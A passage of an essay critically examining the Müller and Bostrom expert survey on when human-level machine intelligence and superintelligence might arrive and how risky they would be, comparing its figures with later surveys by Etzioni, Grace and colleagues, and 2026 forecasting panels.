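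Tom Ziemke, another respondent, found it odd that this question and the next made people who didn't believe in HLMI assume it would exist. He expected their answers to be very difficult to interpret. His complaint is fair, but asking people to assume HLMI separates their views on what would follow from their views on whether it will come at all. Someone who thinks a technology is unlikely can still have a useful opinion about its dangers.

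### Good or bad for humanity

The last of the four questions again assumed that HLMI would exist and continued: "How positive or negative would be overall impact on humanity, in the long run?" Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes. The questionnaire equated the worst of these with "existential catastrophe", an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys its prospects. The table gives the mean probability for each outcome:

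| Group | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| EETN | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| TOP100 | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

For all respondents, the last two columns add up to a 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome, the survey's best-known figure on risk. The first two add up to 52%, so on average respondents thought a good outcome considerably more likely than a bad one. Müller and Bostrom mention only the bad outcomes in their abstract and conclusion.

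The groups disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. The AGI group put it at 24% and the PT-AI group at 18%, against 8% in the TOP100 group and 6% in the Greek group. Müller and Bostrom describe this as a difference between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, but by their own account the vast majority of the AGI group did technical work. The AGI and PT-AI groups were both interested enough in AI's larger questions to attend a conference on the subject. That interest may have made them better informed about the risks, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to attend.

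Müller and Bostrom report these results under the heading "The impact of superintelligence", but their question was about the long-run impact of HLMI. The difference matters little for someone who is sure that superintelligence would soon follow HLMI, but it matters a lot for someone who gives that a 50% chance, as the median TOP100 respondent did. Sandberg and Bostrom had avoided this problem in 2011 by asking about "human-level (and beyond human-level)" machines.

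The PT-AI comments confirm that some respondents had more ordinary troubles in mind. One worried about a society in which a few owners of the technology are super rich and most people have very little. Bill Hibbard thought the main danger was a small group using AI to dominate everyone else, rather than the end of humanity. Richard Sutton, a leading machine learning researcher, objected to the question because it treated the impact on humanity as a single thing and didn't say what to compare it with. The 31% is therefore an estimate of the chance that machines able to do most jobs turn out badly for any reason, not the chance that a superintelligence escapes human control.

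### What Müller and Bostrom concluded

Müller and Bostrom conclude that the experts expect AI to reach overall human ability probably by 2040–50 and very likely by 2075. After that, the experts see a 10% chance of superintelligence within 2 years and a 75% chance within 30 years. In short, the experts think superintelligence will probably arrive in "a few decades" and may well be bad for humanity. Müller and Bostrom consider this reason enough to study its possible impact before it is too late.

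The survey suggests a longer wait for superintelligence than "a few decades". The overall medians give a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2040 and a 75% chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that. Multiplying these gives about a 38% chance that HLMI arrives by 2040 and superintelligence follows by 2070. The total chance of superintelligence by 2070 is higher, because HLMI could also arrive after 2040 and lead quickly to superintelligence, but it is probably not much more than half. Multiplying medians from different questions is a rough method, but it suggests that superintelligence becomes likely only nearly sixty years after the survey.

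Müller and Bostrom also offer a more modest argument that doesn't depend on the survey. They know of no compelling reason to think that progress in AI will stop or that superintelligent systems will be good for humanity, so they conclude that people should investigate the risks.

Müller and Bostrom put the raw data online and hoped that someone would repeat the questionnaire later. They also asked readers to take the results "with some grains of salt", because they had aimed to "gauge the perception, not to get well-founded predictions".

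## How far can the survey be trusted, and how have its numbers held up?

### The people who didn't answer

Roughly 380 of the 549 people on the survey's lists did not respond. If most of them were sceptics, the published dates are too early. Müller and Bostrom anticipated this, and their invitation asked people to reply "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile or misguided. But the invitation also said that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence*, which may have put sceptics off.

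Hubert Dreyfus, one of AI's best-known philosophical critics and a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, refused to answer the questionnaire, which he called biased and a waste of time. He thought talk of imminent superintelligence showed "no understanding of the failure of all work in AI".

Müller and Bostrom then chose 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the PT-AI group and 17 from the TOP100 group, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. The two from the TOP100 group gave an average of 2025 for an even chance of HLMI, 25 years before their group's median. The one from the PT-AI group gave a year well after that group's median of 2048, but the exact year is unclear. The published differences imply 2083 when measured from the group's mean and 2103 when measured from its median, so at least one of the differences is wrong. Müller and Bostrom found no support for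 the concern that non-respondents expected HLMI later, though they admit that the sample was too small to judge confidently.

The check on non-respondents can show almost nothing, because 25 of the 28 people emailed again still didn't answer. Someone who shared Dreyfus's opinion had no more reason to answer the second email than the first. The check also compared only the dates, so it doesn't apply to the risk question. About half of the 29 TOP100 respondents gave 2050 or earlier for an even chance of HLMI, so the survey records that view for only about 15 of the 100 most-cited authors.

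### What pooling did to the risk figure

Müller and Bostrom did not check the AGI group's non-respondents, partly because that group "appears already biased in the opposite direction". Yet the AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 responses. The PT-AI group supplied another 43, so 115 responses, or about two-thirds, came from people who had attended the conferences.

The mix of respondents matters most for the risk question. When groups are weighted by their number of responses, the two conference groups gave an average probability of about 36% to a bad or extremely bad outcome, while the Greek and TOP100 groups gave about 20%. For existential catastrophe alone, the averages were about 22% and 7%. The pooled figure of 31% for a bad or extremely bad outcome is closer to the conference groups' answer because they had twice as many respondents.

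Other weights are just as defensible. Counting the four groups equally gives 28%, and weighting them by the number of people invited gives about 25%. The 31% is calculated correctly, but it reflects this survey's particular mix of people. For the views of prominent AI researchers, the figure to quote is the TOP100 group's 21%, along with its number of respondents, 29.

### Misreadings and copying errors

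The 31% is also an average probability, which readers may mistake for a share of people. If ten experts each give a bad outcome a 31% chance, the average is 31%, but none of them expects a bad outcome. If three are certain of a bad outcome and seven rule it out, the average is 30%. Müller himself made this mistake in the preprint of the book's introduction, where he wrote that "30% of the same experts" expect a bad or very bad outcome.

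The press also misreported the figure for catastrophe. Naked Security's *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an ‘existential threat’*, an article on the security company Sophos's news site, presented a mean probability of 18% as the view of 18% of experts. It also said the Oxford researchers had surveyed 550 experts, which was the number invited. It combined these errors to claim, without support from the survey, that one in twenty prominent AI researchers would still expect the end of humanity even if everyone who hadn't taken part was an optimist.

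Another error is in the dates given by AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, a summary by a research group that specialises in AI forecasting. Its table lists 2022, 2040 and 2075 as the TOP100 group's medians, but those are the medians for all respondents. The TOP100 medians are 2024, 2050 and 2070, so anyone who relies on the summary will think the most-cited researchers expected an even chance of HLMI by 2040 rather than 2050. The same table gives the PT-AI response rate as 43%, but 43 is the number of responses, and the rate was 49%.

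### The 2016 dispute

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in MIT Technology Review arguing that experts do not regard superintelligent AI as a threat. He objected that Bostrom's main evidence on when human-level AI would arrive came from surveys of opinion, and he offered a poll of his own. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the details. In March 2016 the AI association AAAI sent a single question to 193 of its Fellows, researchers it had honoured for long and significant contributions. The question quoted Bostrom's description of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and asked when we would achieve it. Eighty Fellows replied:

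| Share of replies | Expected arrival of superintelligence |
|---|---|
| 67.5% | More than 25 years away |
| 25% | Never |
| 7.5% | Between 10 and 25 years away |
| 0% | Within 10 years |

Etzioni counted anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that few of these experts saw a threat.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. The article pointed out that Etzioni had not asked about a threat, whereas Bostrom had. More than half of the TOP100 respondents had given at least a 15% chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll and was surprised to find himself counted among the unworried. Bostrom's argument also did not depend on an early date, and he had written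 that the survey medians put too little probability on later arrival dates.

Dafoe and Russell also argued that the two polls agree about timing, because more than half of Bostrom's respondents had put a 50% chance of human-level AI more than 25 years away. This is correct if the 25 years are counted from 2012–13. If they are counted from Etzioni's poll, it is borderline for the whole sample, whose median was 2040, but still holds for the TOP100 group. Superintelligence has to come later than human-level AI, so the earlier survey would lead one to expect a majority for "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll.

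The polls agree less about how many experts answer "never". A quarter of the Fellows chose it, while only 4% of the earlier responses gave "never" as the date for an even chance of HLMI. Part of the gap must come from the questions, since superintelligence is harder to achieve than HLMI and Etzioni's respondents couldn't express a probability. But the gap may also mean that the earlier survey missed many senior sceptics, and it is better evidence of this than the three replies to Müller and Bostrom's emails.

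Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said all sides agreed that personal attacks should be avoided, that claims about risk should be based on data, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not answer Dafoe and Russell's clearly correct objection that his own data contained nothing about risk.

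### How much the wording matters

A much larger survey has since tested the kind of question used in the 2012–13 poll. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports answers collected in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace has led this survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It is therefore the closest thing to the repeat that Müller and Bostrom hoped for.

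Only 15% of those invited to the 2023 survey took part, about half the rate of the 2012–13 survey. But Grace and colleagues paid participants, gave few hints about the subject in advance, and found that most groups responded at similar rates. Fewer than 8% of participants had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than humans, so enthusiasts are unlikely to have dominated the sample. The same can't be said of the 2012–13 survey, because so many of its participants were conference-goers.

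Grace and colleagues randomly gave half of their respondents fixed-probabilities questions like those in the 2012–13 poll. The other half got fixed-years questions and gave the probability of HLMI within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Both versions measure the same belief, so the answers should agree. But the first half put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second half put it 34 years away.

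Müller and Bostrom asked only the version of the question that produces earlier dates. Their overall median was 2040, about 27 years away, and doubling that interval would move the median to the late 2060s. No one can tell whether the effect of the wording would have been as large in 2012–13, but it went in the same direction in Grace's surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023.

A second change of wording made an even bigger difference. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, the answers gave an even chance by 2047. When they asked about every *occupation* instead, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues do not know why they are 69 years apart. They note that people who got the occupations question had first considered specific jobs, such as surgeon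 and truck driver, and tried to name one that machines would take over last. Thinking about particular jobs may have made them more aware of the difficulties.

The method of analysis also adds uncertainty. Grace's team fits a curve to each person's answers and then averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgment calls. Müller and Bostrom just took the median of the years people gave.

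### Comparing the definitions before the dates

The two surveys define HLMI differently, so the change from 2040 in the earlier survey to 2047 in the later one does not by itself show that researchers became more cautious. In 2012–13, HLMI meant a machine that could do *most* professions *as well as* a typical human. In 2023, it meant machines that could do *every* task *better and more cheaply* than human workers, which is far harder.

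The 2047 date also combines answers to the two versions of the question. In 2023, respondents who got the fixed-probabilities version put a 50% chance 17 years away, in 2040. The older survey gave the same year for a much less demanding target, so on the closest comparison available, expectations had moved earlier. Grace's combined date barely changed between the 2016 survey (2061) and the 2022 survey (2060), then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT.

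The questions about what follows HLMI are easier to compare, because their wording barely changed. Grace and colleagues found a mean probability of 9% for an extremely bad outcome in 2023, down from 14% in 2022. In 2012–13, the TOP100 group's mean was 8% and the pooled mean was 18%. Grace's respondents gave a median probability of 50% in 2016 and 60% in 2023 that machines would be vastly better than humans within 30 years of HLMI. The TOP100 group had given 50%, and the pooled sample 75%. On both questions, the 2023 answers are closer to those of the TOP100 group, the most-cited researchers, than to the pooled figures, which suggests that the conference groups made the pooled sample unrepresentative. However, the 2022 figure of 14% is slightly closer to the pooled 18%.

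The median answer for an extremely bad outcome in 2023 was 5%, below the mean because a minority gave high estimates. Müller and Bostrom published only means for this question, and their typical respondent was probably less worried than the 18% mean suggests, too. Still, 38% of respondents in 2023 gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance.

### Forecasts in 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others, along with "superforecasters", people with an excellent forecasting record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the April and May 2026 round. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a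 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

| Target and year of survey | What machines must be able to do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical human, at any cost | 2040 |
| HLMI, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour, 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |
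| AGI, 2026 | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a professional at the 90th percentile, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The AGI date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not reach agreement this century. Including it moves the date with a 50% chance to the late 2050s, by a rough calculation from the panel's medians. The date also depends on when the panel recognises AGI, which could be a while after the machines exist.

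Even this panel has probably underestimated the pace of AI progress. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 an AI model would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's model Mythos reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. In an earlier round, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted scores of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on a hard programming benchmark. The best score was already 53% at the end of 2025, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

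Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, scored 18 months of forecasts. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. In 2025, members of the LEAP panel had disagreed widely about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts put the chance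 at 81%, and another quarter put it at only 30%.

Some forecasters have since moved their dates much closer. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports experts who think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. The median respondent in 2012–13 gave a much easier target only a 50% chance by 2040. "AI 2027", a scenario of especially fast progress, has been one of the more accurate forecasts, and Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as quickly as it described.

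People who publish such early dates have often chosen to specialise in the subject, so their dates raise the same doubt as the AGI group's did. Underestimating progress on benchmarks also doesn't prove that someone's date for general AI is too late. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the year's results about as well as those who expected it later. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Still, experts' recent errors have mostly been underestimates of progress, so I would not treat 2050 as a cautious middle estimate.

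Newer polls also ask about policy. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. That result can't be compared with the 31%, because someone might want a slowdown whether they put the chance of disaster at 5% or 50%.

### What can be scored so far

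The median year for a 10% chance of HLMI was 2022, the only one of the three overall medians that has passed. No machine could do most human jobs by then, but an event with a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten, so this is very weak evidence about the respondents' judgment. A straight line between the median years for a 10% and a 50% chance gives about a one in five chance of HLMI by the end of 2026.

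Whether HLMI exists now depends partly on whether "most human professions" in its definition includes physical ones. If it does, AI systems don't qualify, because they cannot do the work of a plumber or a nurse, even though they can solve open problems in mathematics. If it means only desk jobs, they come much closer. The lack of a large effect on employment doesn't rule out HLMI, because employers may take years to adopt what machines can already do. Hiroshi Yamakawa's prediction of HLMI between 2017 and 2025 was too early on the ordinary reading of the definition, but the median dates of 2040 and 2075 can't be judged yet. Neither can the answers on superintelligence and on the impact on humanity, since both questions assumed that HLMI already existed.

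The ranking of research approaches can be judged provisionally. Cognitive science, which came first, looks overrated. Neural networks, hardware and data, which modern language models combine, came close behind the leaders, but about 60% of respondents did not tick neural networks. The exact order below first place means little, because only about a dozen more respondents chose the second-place approach than the seventh.

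The options also make the answers hard to score. Almost a third of respondents ticked "Other method(s) currently completely unknown". The transformer, the design behind modern language models, is a kind of neural network, but it dates from 2017 and nobody in 2012 could have named it. Respondents who chose neural networks and those who chose unknown methods therefore both have some claim to have been right. Hardly anyone chose robotics, but it could still turn out to be essential if HLMI has to include physical work.
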